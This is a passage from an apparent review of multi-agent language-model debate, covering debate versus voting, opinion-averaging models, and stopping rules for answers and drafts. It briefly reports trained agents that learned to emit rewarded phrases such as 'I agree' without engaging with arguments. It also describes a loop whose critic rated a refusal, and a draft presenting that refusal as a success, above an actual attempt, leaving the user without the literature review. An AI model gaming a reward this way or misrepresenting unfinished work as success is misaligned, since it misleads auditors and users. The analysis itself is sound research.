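Choi and colleagues also tried to push agents' beliefs towards the right answer. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. They also tried two rules that don't need the key. One told agents to keep any answer that matched the majority, and the other made them adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules improved on ordinary debate, but neither beat the plain vote's 76.9%.

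### A theorem that debate beats voting

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion, and pair it with a test for when to stop. Their agents judge answers, for example by deciding which of two responses is better. In the theory, each agent is unsure which "concept", or interpretation of the task, is the right one, and treats its peers' responses as evidence about it. Hu and colleagues state a theorem that debate ends with a higher chance of a correct answer than a vote on the first responses. Its main assumptions are:

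- Agents answer correctly more often under the right interpretation than under any other.
- The task itself is more probable under the right interpretation than under any other.
- No agent rules out an interpretation in advance.
- Given an interpretation, the agents' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one first response is more probable under the right interpretation than under any other.

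The last assumption ensures that the debate starts with a correct argument, so the theorem does not cover groups in which every agent starts with a wrong one. Independence is also doubtful once agents have read and copied one another.

Even with these assumptions, the proof has a gap. It requires accuracy to rise whenever at least one response in a round favours the right interpretation, but misleading responses can outweigh a good one. Suppose an agent gives the right interpretation a 60% chance, or odds of 3 to 2. One peer's argument is twice as probable under the right interpretation, while two others are each three times as probable under the wrong one. Multiplying the odds by 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 gives odds of 1 to 3, so the agent's belief in the right interpretation falls from 60% to 25%.

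The proof also treats the advantage of a vote over a single agent as negligible for large groups, which leaves out the effect that makes voting a strong competitor. If seven independent agents are each right two-thirds of the time, their vote is right 83% of the time, and the advantage grows as more agents join.

Hu and colleagues' own experiments do not consistently favour debate. They ran seven agents for up to ten rounds on six benchmarks, two of which included images and left out Llama:

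| Model | Debate better | Vote better | Tied | Debate's largest gain | Debate's largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.1 points | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3.6 points | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 points | – |

Debate won 15 of the 22 comparisons, lost six and tied one. In 17 of the 22, the difference was smaller than the reported error on each score. Gemini, which had the highest score on every benchmark, gained on all six, so more capable agents may be better at recognising a good argument. But the vote used only the seven first answers, while the debate could use about ten times as many model calls, so a vote with the same number of calls might have done as well.

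The two theorems differ in what agents learn from their peers. In Choi and colleagues' model, agents count answers, while in Hu and colleagues' model they can recognise sound reasoning as evidence for the right interpretation. GPT-4o's behaviour fell between the two models in Hao and colleagues' experiment, where it was only slightly more likely to adopt a correct answer than to abandon one.

### Weighting answers by confidence

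Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep the counting rule but let confident answers count for more. Each agent attaches a confidence to its answer, and its peers add that amount in place of 1. The new belief is then a weighted average:

new belief = λ × (old belief) + (1 − λ) × (share of confidence behind the right answer)

Here λ = S / (S + D), where S is the agent's old total weight and D is the total confidence it reads. If agents tend to be more confident when they are right, the second term should on average exceed the old belief. Zhu and colleagues conclude that expected belief then drifts upwards.

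In the three-agent example, suppose right answers come with confidence 1 and wrong ones with confidence 0.5. One round then raises the average belief from 0.67 to 0.72. If the confidences are swapped, the average falls to 0.61. Language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so asking for confidence without checking it can make the result worse.

A vote that weights the three first answers by confidence and breaks ties at random uses the same information, and it gives the right result 85% of the time without any discussion. Zhu and colleagues' main comparison does not include such a vote, which would show whether the benefit comes from discussing the answers or from knowing how confident each agent is.

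Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models to report their confidence accurately and to use the confidence their peers reported. On six benchmarks, the trained debaters beat an ordinary majority vote in 11 of 12 comparisons, mostly by two points or less. The largest gain was with Llama on difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 29.0% to 35.2%. However, a version that started from more varied answers and learned to combine them without using confidence reached 35.0%, so training may explain most of that gain.

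During training, the agents stopped engaging with each other's reasoning and gave only final answers. Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". An auditor reading transcripts from agents trained this way can't treat those phrases as evidence that one agent has considered another's argument.

They also tried to get the right answer into the debate more often by sampling ten answers and keeping five that are as varied as possible. With Qwen, at least one of the five starting answers was right 91% of the time, compared with 79% for five random answers. But choosing for variety can also lower the share of right answers. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the selected five include only three right ones, so the share drops from 80% to 60%. Under plain counting, this selection would lower the expected belief,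 so it helps only if the agents can tell which of the varied answers is right.

### Closed discussions and outside evidence

Information theory sets a more general limit. Let Y be the right answer, E everything the agents have at the start (the question, their documents and what they learned in training) and T the transcript of their discussion. If nothing else about Y enters the discussion, then:

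I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; E)

I(Y; T) measures how much reading the transcript T reduces uncertainty about the right answer Y. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that rewriting and recombining material cannot add information about Y.

The limit applies to the group as a whole. An agent can still learn from a peer with a different document, as in InfoDelphi. Discussion may also still beat voting, because a vote ignores the agents' reasons. The limit hardly matters in mathematics, where the wording of a problem already determines the answer and the difficulty is in working it out. For a forecast, or a fact that none of the agents knows, further rounds cannot supply the missing information.

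Outside evidence removes the restriction because it adds to E. An agent might run a program, open a source or ask someone who was there. Zhu and colleagues do not apply their formula to such evidence, but the extension is simple. Suppose that the three agents with weights 2 and 1 read one another's answers, unweighted by confidence, and also see the result of a test that is right 95% of the time. If they give the test a weight of 3, the expected belief in the right answer is:

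(2 + 2 + 3 × 0.95) / 9 = 0.76

The first 2 is the original weight, and the second is the expected number of right answers from the three agents. Without the test, belief would have stayed at 0.67. If the test were right only half the time, the expected belief would fall to 0.61. A designer should therefore spend effort on checks that are more reliable than the agents.

### Averaging models

When agents exchange numbers, such as probabilities, researchers often borrow models of opinion change in human groups. In the DeGroot model, an agent moves part of the way towards its peers:

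new opinion = own opinion + ε × (peers' average − own opinion)

The Friedkin–Johnsen model also pulls each agent back towards its first opinion:

new opinion = λ × (DeGroot result) + (1 − λ) × (own first opinion)

Suppose two agents start at 20 and 80, with ε and λ both set to 0.5. Under DeGroot, they meet at 50 after one round. Under Friedkin–Johnsen, they move to 35 and 65 and stay there. If the true value is 90, the agents can't reach it under either model, because both models keep every opinion within the range of the initial opinions. Averaging can still cancel out errors, but DeGroot agents in a connected network end up agreeing whatever the truth is, so their eventual agreement is not evidence that they are right.

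#### Hidden anchors

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) tested whether real agents' probabilities stay within the range of their starting values. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, giving probabilities for their top five candidates. They then revised these over five rounds, each reading one neighbour's answers. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting value.

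Pokharel and Dantu explain such runs by giving each agent a hidden anchor, an internal belief that keeps pulling on its stated opinion:

change in opinion = α × (neighbour's opinion − own opinion) + β × (anchor − own opinion)

This becomes the DeGroot model if β is zero, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model if the anchor is the agent's first opinion. The researchers estimated the anchors from some runs on each case and used them to predict the changes in another run. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions were no better than always predicting the average change.

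| | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which belief in the right diagnosis rose more than 10 points above the starting range | 77% | 23% | 27% |
| Prediction score, hidden anchors | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.94 |
| Prediction score, better of the two averaging models | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Runs that ended on the right diagnosis | 43% | 57% | 57% |

Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the hidden-anchor model clearly improved predictions only for Llama. Llama was also the least accurate language model, so leaving the starting range is not a sign of approaching the truth. An anchor pulls an agent towards the language model's existing belief, whether or not it is correct.

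Some of the escapes may also be due to chance, because the later rounds give each of the three agents five opportunities to exceed the highest of three starting values. All three models did so by at least a small margin in about 75% of runs. The experiment had no reflection control, so an agent that becomes more confident each time it is asked again would appear to have an anchor even if it had learned nothing from its neighbour.

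#### Measured coupling

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measured how far a model moves towards a neighbour by varying the neighbour's stated opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A "coupling gain" of 0 means the model ignores the neighbour, and 1 means it fully adopts the neighbour's opinion. The gains of five leading models from the first half of 2026 ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In a check on these two models, a number that was not presented as anyone's opinion moved them nearly as much as a neighbour's opinion did.

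Yang also tested whether a group's final opinion comes from its members' starting positions or from the model's default position. He started groups at different average opinions and compared each group's starting average with its final one. On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, the final average closely followed the starting one. On whether the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups moved strongly towards the models' default position wherever they started.

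The difference matters most on questions with a known answer, such as what percentage of the Earth's surface water covers (about 71%). Groups of Qwen3.7-Max agents ended near 71 whether their assigned starting opinions averaged 15 or 90, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups ended close to where they started. Yang calls the Qwen result an artifact because it does not come from social influence. For a designer who wants correct answers, it is the better outcome when the model's own belief is right. The discussion did not discover the answer in either case, which is a reason to record each agent's blind answer before assigning it a position.

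How agents behaved in pairs did not predict how they would behave in groups. When agents debated in ordinary prose, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups converged, although these models had the lowest coupling gains in pairs. DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed divided. How far a model moved when it faced several written opinions at once did predict this split, and across 16 models it correlated with how closely groups converged (|r| = 0.70). A designer who wants to know how easily agents will yield should therefore test them in the format and group size of the real loop.

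#### The shape of the network

Changing who reads whom did not alter which of Yang's groups converged most, but it did change how far they converged. These figures give the remaining spread of opinion in groups of six, on the 0 to 100 scale:

| Neighbours each agent reads | Claude and GPT-5.5 groups | DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 35–36 | 64–72 |
| Four | 7.6–8.6 | 57–75 |
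| All five | 3.0–4.6 | 59–76 |

The number of neighbours made a large difference for models that yield but almost none for models that resist. Yang found the same split in groups of ten and when the starting opinions were lopsided.

In Choi and colleagues' two-round debates, average accuracy changed by less than a point when agents read only some of their peers' answers instead of all of them. It fell by about eight points with both models when all the answers went through one central agent. A designer can therefore reduce how much agents read by giving each one fewer neighbours, but should be more cautious about having one agent rewrite the answer for everyone else.

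## When to stop: questions with a fixed set of answers

A loop uses less computation when each agent reads fewer answers or when the loop ends sooner. When a question has a fixed set of answers, a program can compare the agents' answers after every round without interpreting any text, and a stopping rule can use the result. The simplest rules count rounds or matching answers, while others use statistics from past debates to estimate whether to continue.

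### Counting rounds and matching answers

The most common stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. On easy questions the agents usually agree from the start, so extra rounds waste calls and give a persuasive mistake more chances to spread. On hard questions the loop may end before a correction has reached every agent, or continue long after the agents have stopped making progress.

A unanimity rule ends the loop once all the agents give the same answer. Hu and colleagues used one in their debates among seven judges, with a limit of ten rounds and a majority vote if the judges still disagreed. A majority threshold, such as five agents out of seven, is easier to reach but lets more wrong answers through. Suppose seven agents choose independently between two options, and a program applies each rule to their first answers:

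| Chance that each agent is right | Seven of seven: loop stops | Wrong when it stops | Five of seven: loop stops | Wrong when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (easy) | 48% | almost never | 97% | 0.02% |
| 60% (hard) | 3% | 6% | 52% | 19% |
| 40% (misleading) | 3% | 94% | 52% | 81% |

On easy questions, requiring unanimity leads to unnecessary discussion in about half the cases. The threshold rule avoids that, but on hard questions nearly a fifth of its early stops give a wrong answer. Neither rule helps with a misleading question, because agreement then indicates the wrong answer. Copies of one model would reach unanimity more often, including on wrong answers.

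In Hu and colleagues' published procedure, the program tests for unanimity only after the judges have read one another's answers. It therefore runs a round even when the blind answers already match, although agreement between blind answers is the stronger kind.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, compared a short fixed limit with adaptive rules. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini answered questions from five benchmarks, and in each later round each agent read the responses of two randomly chosen peers. The first answers count as round one, so round three comes after two exchanges.

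| Stopping rule | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop at round 14 | 76.9% | 57,400 |
| Always stop at round 3 | 77.3% | 12,400 |
| Stop when the leading answer survives two updates | 76.1% | 13,800 |
| The same, but also require low uncertainty | 77.2% | 18,600 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the rules, but fourteen rounds take much more computation than three. The adaptive rules had little chance to save rounds because both need two stable updates, so they can't stop before round three, when the short fixed limit always stops. A rule that could stop at the first answers might have done better on easy questions.

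Half of the uncertainty score measures how widely the answers are spread, and the other half is the share of agents that have just changed their answer. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the loop stops when it falls below one third. This can happen once the agents stop changing their answers, even if they still disagree. For example, if eight agents split four to four and none changes its answer, the score is only 0.17, so the loop stops and returns one side's answer.

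Whether three rounds were enough depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna scored higher at round three than at round fourteen on all three benchmarks tried, but GPT-4.1 scored only 91.3% on school mathematics after three rounds and 96.0% after fourteen. A designer should therefore choose the round limit by testing the model and task the loop will use.

Once a debate stops, the system still has to choose an answer. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a model trained to decide both when to end a debate and which answer to return. With Llama 3.1 8B agents, it averaged 57.3% over five benchmarks. The average was 52.3% when the model decided only when to stop and the answer was chosen by majority vote, and 51.9% when the model chose only the answer, after a fixed three rounds.

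### A stability test for a batch of questions

Hu and colleagues also propose a statistical rule, which follows a whole batch of questions and stops when the judges' accuracy across the batch settles. After each round, the program does the following:

1. For every question, it counts how many of the seven judges are right.
2. It fits a Beta-Binomial mixture to those counts.
3. It measures how far the fitted distribution has moved since the previous round, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
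4. It stops once that distance has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

A binomial distribution describes how many judges are right if each has the same chance of being right. In a Beta-Binomial distribution, that chance varies from question to question. The mixture combines two Beta-Binomial distributions, which suits debates because judges tend to end up unanimous, correct on some questions and wrong on others. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired responses, the number of correct judges had clustered at zero and seven by the second round.

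The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If the fitted model puts 30% of questions below a success rate of one half after round three and 33% after round four, the gap at that point is 0.03, and the distance is at least that large. Requiring the distance to stay small for two rounds reduces the risk of stopping during a temporary dip. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on an image-judging benchmark, the distance fell below 0.05 by round three, rose again, and settled only from round six.

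The first step needs an answer key, so the rule as written can't be used to decide when to stop on questions without known answers. It can help a designer choose a fixed number of rounds from a labelled sample. Counting the judges who chose the most popular answer would remove the need for a key, but Hu and colleagues did not test that version.

The rule can also end the debates while individual answers are still changing. If all seven judges switch from right to wrong on one question and from wrong to right on another, the counts for the batch stay the same and the distance is zero.

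In the experiments, the rule stopped after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after all ten. The rule looks less useful when compared with a fixed limit of three rounds. With Gemini, it took four to eight rounds and was more accurate by only 0.03 to 0.61 points, far less than the standard errors of two to six points. Hu and colleagues say the adaptive rule used fewer rounds on average than the fixed limit, but all six of its round counts are above three.

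### A sequential test for one debate

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applies Wald's sequential probability ratio test to a single debate. The test takes observations one at a time and stops when they favour one of two hypotheses strongly enough, in this case that the agents have converged or that they have not. Each observation is an agreement score between 0 and 1, which a judge model gives after reading the agents' latest positions.

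The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect scores from past debates of both kinds and fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1, to each set.
2. Choose how often the test may make each kind of error. With 5% for both, the upper threshold is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the lower one is −2.94.
3. After each round, divide the new score's probability density under the "converged" curve by its density under the other curve. Add the logarithm of that ratio to a running total.
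4. Stop and report consensus if the total reaches 2.94, or stop and report no consensus if it falls to −2.94. Otherwise run another round, up to a limit of eight.

In one of Morandi's simulations, scores follow Beta(6, 3) when agents have converged, with a mean of 0.67, and Beta(3.5, 6) when they have not, with a mean of 0.37. For a score s, the amount to add works out as:

2.5 × ln(s) − 3 × ln(1 − s) − 0.577

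Suppose the judge gives 0.60 in the first round and 0.70 in the second:

| Round | Score | Amount added | Running total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | continue |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2.14 | 3.04 | stop, consensus |

The total passes the threshold of 2.94 in round two, when the two scores together are about 21 times as likely under convergence as without it. The threshold corresponds to a ratio of 19. A first score above about 0.76 would end the debate at once, and one below about 0.27 would end it with a report of no consensus.

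The error targets hold only if the scores are independent from round to round and the debate stays in one state. Morandi simulated correlated scores and found that even a fairly strong correlation (0.6) raised the error rates only to about 7%. The fixed-state assumption is more of a problem, because a debate is meant to move agents from disagreement to agreement. If the agents start far apart, with a score of 0.35, the total begins at −1.91, and they then need three rounds at 0.70 to reach the threshold instead of two.

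#### Results on two benchmarks

In the simulations, the test needed about 2.4 rounds on average, about half as many as a fixed five-round debate. This is weak evidence about real debates, because Morandi chose the curves to produce a planned average. The experiment with real models is more informative. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 200 questions each from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). Claude also served as the judge.

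For this experiment, Morandi fitted the curves to 40 separate questions with known answers from each benchmark, one curve for debates that ended with the right answer and one for debates that ended with a wrong answer. The test therefore checked for agreement on a right answer, which is more useful than agreement alone.

| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
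| GSM8K | Vote on first answers | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five fixed rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | Vote on first answers | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU | Five fixed rounds | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K the test used about a quarter of the calls that five rounds took. It usually made four calls, three for answers and one for a judgement, so on nearly every question it stopped before any agent had read another's answer. A plain vote on three first answers used even fewer calls and was at least as accurate. None of the accuracy differences within a benchmark is statistically significant, as Morandi acknowledges. The test did save calls compared with a debate, but the debate wasn't worth running on these questions.

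On MMLU, the test reached its eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions and used twice as much compute as five fixed rounds. The agreement score contained almost no information about correctness. In the fitted curves, it averaged 0.95 for debates that ended wrong and 0.93 for debates that ended right, so no score moved the running total far. The agents picked the same option whether or not it was right, and the judge correctly reported that they agreed.

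Morandi treats this result as a useful warning, because a designer can compare the two curves before running the test. If the curves overlap almost completely, it makes more sense to take a vote than to run every debate to the limit. But 40 questions are too few for a reliable comparison. At the accuracies in the table, 40 MMLU questions would produce on average two or three debates that end in a wrong answer, and 40 GSM8K questions would usually produce at most one. A designer with strong agents would have to search for questions the agents get wrong before fitting the second curve.

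### Acting on an answer or passing it to a person

A loop can also end by passing the question to a person. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the user sets the share of all questions on which the system may act on a wrong answer. After each of up to four rounds, a program summarizes the debate with two numbers, the agents' average probability for the leading answer and that answer's lead over the runner-up. It then looks up similar past debates with known answers and calculates how often their leading answer was right.

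The program subtracts two safety margins from that share, one because the past debates are only similar to the current one and one for sampling error. If the result is high enough, the system acts. If it isn't high enough within four rounds, a person decides. Because the rule uses past results, it can adapt to the task, where the same degree of agreement can mean different things on easy and hard questions.

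The sampling margin for k past debates is:

√( ln(4 × 3 / 0.03) / (2k) )

The 4 is the number of rounds, the 3 is the number of neighbourhood sizes tried, and 0.03 is the allowed chance that the bound fails. For the largest neighbourhood, 512 debates, the margin is 0.076, so even if all 512 answers were right, the bound would guarantee a reliability of only about 92%. After the paper's other allowances, the system can act only if the user allows at least 13% of its actions to be wrong.

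On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, only about 5% of the agents' final answers were wrong, so a system that acted on every answer would have stayed well within such a budget. This makes it less impressive that the method used only 9% to 12% of its budget on the datasets where it acted. The method is more useful on hard questions such as the MuSR puzzles, where about a third of the final answers were wrong and acting on all of them would be reckless.

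### Swaps and deadlocks

A debate can also stall, and a program can recognise some stalls from the answers alone. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for two agents that run on different models. If AB means that the first agent answers A and the second answers B, the answers in a swap go AB, BA, AB, because each agent adopts the other's answer at the same time. In a deadlock, they go AB, AB, AB.

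The program keeps a counter for each pattern. The swap counter rises by one when each agent has just taken the other's previous answer, and the deadlock counter rises by one when both have kept their own. A counter returns to zero whenever its pattern breaks. The debate ends when either counter reaches two, the agents agree, or they reach the round limit. If the answers keep changing in other ways, for example from AB to AC to BC, neither counter rises and the debate continues to the limit.

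If the debate ends without agreement, the system calls in new agents to vote, and the two original agents have no say. Some of the newcomers answer from scratch, while a larger group first reads a summary of the last round. The independent answers get extra weight only if they all match. On MMLU, with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B as the first pair, the questions ended at these stages:

| Where the question ended | Share of questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
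|---|---|---|---|
| First answers agreed | 80.1% | 92.2% | 980 |
| Debate between the pair | 14.3% | 64.3% | 5,695 |
| Vote by new agents | 5.6% | 62.2% | 6,736 |

Stopping at the first agreement had almost no effect on accuracy here. When Liu and colleagues turned off the agreement check, token use doubled and accuracy went from 86.3% to 86.4%. The check depended on having two different models, since accuracy fell to 82.8% when both agents used the same one.

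The stall detectors also saved tokens. Without them, the system used 2,753 tokens per MMLU question, versus 1,977 with them, and accuracy was 0.3 points lower. On GPQA-Diamond, removing them lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 51.5%, but the difference is only five questions out of 198. Longer debates did not help on these hard questions. Accuracy was 55.1% with a limit of two rounds and 50.0% with six.

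The stage at which a question was settled is worth reporting with the answer, because a user who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the models agreed independently or needed a debate or a vote. Answers that two different models gave without seeing each other's were right 92% of the time, while those that needed a debate or a vote were right less than two thirds of the time. The questions that reached a debate or a vote were harder, so the drop does not show that debate did harm.

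HCP-MAD sends swaps and deadlocks to the same vote, although they may need different treatment. In a swap, both agents are easily persuaded. A deadlock is more likely to reflect a real dispute, so the agents' reasons are worth keeping even after a vote settles the answer.

### Deciding whether to debate at all

If most questions need no debate, a system can try to identify the ones that do before calling a second agent. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) began by measuring how often debate changes whether the answer is right. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on medical exam questions, a debate in the style of Liang and colleagues corrected a single agent's wrong answer on 11.9% of questions and spoiled a right one on 6.6%. On the remaining 81.5%, it made no difference to whether the answer was right.

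Their system, iMAD, asks one agent to answer, argue against its own answer, and state its confidence in both sides. A program then extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, readability and the type of question. A small neural network turns these into a score, and a score below 0.7 triggers a debate. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets that were not among the six in the test, three of which appear here:

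| | Medical exams | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single agent | 76.6% | 71.3% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy, debate on every question | 81.9% | 76.4% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy, iMAD | 82.0% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| Questions that iMAD sent to debate | 13.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% |
| Tokens per question, debate on every question | 4,034 | 3,446 | 3,348 |
| Tokens per question, iMAD | 1,300 | 1,025 | 1,010 |

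On the medical questions, the debates that iMAD triggered corrected 7.1% of all answers and changed 1.7% from right to wrong, which raised accuracy by 5.4 points. Debating every question corrected more answers but also introduced more errors, for a gain of 5.3 points. Selective debate therefore missed some corrections, but it avoided about as many new errors and used a third of the tokens.

The large gain on GSM8K may not carry over to other systems. The single-agent score of 71.3% is low for this model, which in another study scored 88.4% on GSM-Symbolic, a set of reworded GSM8K problems. Fan and colleagues limited each output to 512 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short, and a gate can easily detect an unfinished solution.

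#### Using the model's confidence

A simpler gate would trigger a debate only when the model's confidence is low. Fan and colleagues found that confidence scores were a poor guide, because wrong answers often had high scores, sometimes higher than those of right answers. DOWN, a system they used for comparison, triggered a debate when confidence fell below 0.8. It scored 79.2% on the medical questions, between the scores of the single agent and iMAD.

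*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* had more success using the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Its system, LASE, takes the lowest probability among the tokens of the final answer. On 500 competition mathematics problems, 85.5% of answers were right when this probability was at least 0.99, and 50.9% were right when it was below 0.50. LASE also measures how widely the model's probability is spread over alternative tokens, and treats an answer as uncertain if either measure crosses its threshold.

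When the first agent, called the leader, is uncertain, LASE adds other agents one at a time. A "devil's advocate" criticizes the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader is still uncertain, another agent offers hints, and an expert agent may then join. The process ends as soon as the leader's new answer passes the confidence test.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash on those problems, LASE scored 87.2% using 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote among seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a single agent scored 80.0% with 700. With GPT-4.1-mini, LASE improved on the single agent by only 1.2 points. Raising one threshold increased the share of problems sent for help from 21% to 43%, but accuracy rose by just one point. Many of the extra problems evidently had answers that were already right or that the helpers couldn't fix.

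Wrong answers given with high confidence never reach a second agent. In the most confident group, 14.5% of answers were still wrong. LASE accepts these errors in exchange for efficiency, and argues that forcing a debate would rarely help because the supporters are copies of the leader. HCP-MAD avoids relying on copies by using a different model as the second agent, but it has to generate two answers to every question.

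A gate also leaves an auditor less to examine, because a skipped question has no second answer to compare. On the medical exams, about 18% of the answers iMAD accepted without debate were wrong, compared with 20% of those it debated. The lack of a recorded dispute is therefore almost no evidence that an answer is right. A designer could send a random sample of skipped questions to a different model and record how often it disagrees, which would give a rough idea of what the gate misses.

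## When to stop: drafts, plans and reports

A program can easily check whether two multiple-choice answers match, but two drafts of a report rarely use the same words, even when their content is the same. "The clinic should open on Saturdays" and "Weekend hours are worth introducing, starting with Saturday" make the same recommendation. Two drafts could also be nearly identical and both omit the fact that the clinic has no weekend staff. Stopping rules for text therefore rely on indirect signs that the work is finished, such as small changes between drafts, a high score from a critic or the approval of every reviewer.

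### Distance between successive drafts

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar directions. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, compares each draft with the one before it:

distance = 1 − cos(angle between the two vectors)

One agent writes an answer, a second criticises it, and the first revises it, for up to six drafts. The loop stops when the distance between successive drafts has stayed below 0.06 for two revisions in a row. A fuller version also has a judge model score each draft on measures such as faithfulness to the sources. Shrivastava says that both small changes and flat quality are required for stopping, but the published code stops when either occurs, or when the critic approves the draft.

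The test used 60 questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. After six drafts, the average quality score was 0.670 out of 1.

| Stopping rule | Average drafts | Tokens, compared with six drafts | Quality, compared with six drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small distance | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Fuller version with a judge | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval | 6.00 | 0% | 0.000 |
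| Always three drafts | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always one draft | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |

The distance rule saved over a third of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but stopping at three drafts saved more. The fuller version used the most tokens because of its judge, even though it wrote fewer drafts. The first draft scored highest, though that difference could be due to chance. As Shrivastava acknowledges, these questions have short answers that leave little to revise, so a test on long documents might give different results.

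Shrivastava also calculates that picking the best-scoring draft for every question would raise quality by 0.115, and calls finding that draft the main open problem. The possible gain is smaller than that, because scores from a small model are noisy, and the highest of six would be above average even if all six drafts were equally good.

The embedding distance between drafts can miss important changes and omissions. In one example, an answer about whether cypress and ajuga are both genera grew from 110 words to 162 between the third and fourth drafts, yet the distance was only 0.007. An embedding summarises a whole text, so adding a caveat or deleting a "not" may hardly change it, and an omission that persists from draft to draft doesn't change it at all.

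A small distance between drafts can also mean that the writer is ignoring the critic. *AstroReview* (2025), which describes a system for reviewing and revising telescope proposals, reports that the writer sometimes responded to feedback with near-duplicate edits, while the reviewer repeated much the same comments. The system checks whether the similarity between drafts exceeds 0.90 (a distance below 0.10) and whether the reviewer's score has settled. Using both tests reduces the risk of stopping on a chance result, but a writer that changes nothing will probably get the same score again and pass both. To catch this, a program would also have to check whether the writer had dealt with the comments.

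### A critic's score

The document-writing system that Waites built stops when its critic gives a draft 85 points out of 100. In 98 projects with complete scores, the score rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first and last drafts, and projects took 4.3 iterations on average. The rise is weak evidence that the documents improved, because the same critic's scores were used both to decide when to stop and to measure the result. A loop that stops when the score is high will always end with a high score.

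Repeated scoring also gives a mediocre draft several chances to pass. Suppose a draft deserves 80 and the critic's scores vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 5. Each review then has a 16% chance of reaching 85. If the writer submits four drafts of this quality, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. Having a fresh critic rescore the accepted draft would catch many of these cases.

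A high score does not always mean the task is complete. In the literature-review task described earlier, the critic gave the bare bibliography 28 points and the refusal 85. A further draft, which presented the refusal as a success for the institution, scored 92. Refusing was the right decision, but the user still had no literature review.

Overall scores can also rise mainly because the writing gets clearer. *HLER* (2026) describes a system that produces empirical economics papers and has a reviewer agent score them from 1 to 10. Over 12 runs, the average score rose from 4.8 for first drafts to 6.3 for final ones. Clarity improved by 2.1 points and the credibility of the causal analysis by 1.4, but novelty improved by only 0.3. A stopping rule based on the overall score could accept a paper whose central idea is still as weak as in the first draft.

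#### Small changes and a minimum score

Jia and colleagues combine a test for small changes with a minimum for each kind of quality. In their mathematical-modelling system, the Theorist scores a proposal's coherence (T) and the Pragmatist scores its fit to the data (P), both from 0 to 1. A moderator combines the two:

G = λ × T + (1 − λ) × P

The debate ends when G has changed by less than a set tolerance and both T and P are above a set floor. If that doesn't happen within six rounds, the system returns the proposal with the highest G, which may not be the last one.

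With GPT-4o, the first proposals averaged 0.82 for coherence but only 0.41 for fit. The floor prevents the system from accepting such a lopsided proposal just because it has stopped changing. One round of criticism lowered coherence to 0.74 and raised fit to 0.68. Debates with DeepSeek-R1 took 3.6 rounds on average, and 94% met the stopping condition. With Qwen-2.5-72B they took 4.8 rounds, and 82% met it.

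The combined score can stay the same even when the proposal changes a lot. With λ at 0.5, G stays at 0.70 if T falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and P rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Tracking T and P separately would solve this. The Theorist also grades the coherence of its own proposals, which is harder to correct for because a generous grader can score them above any minimum.

### A plateau in information gain

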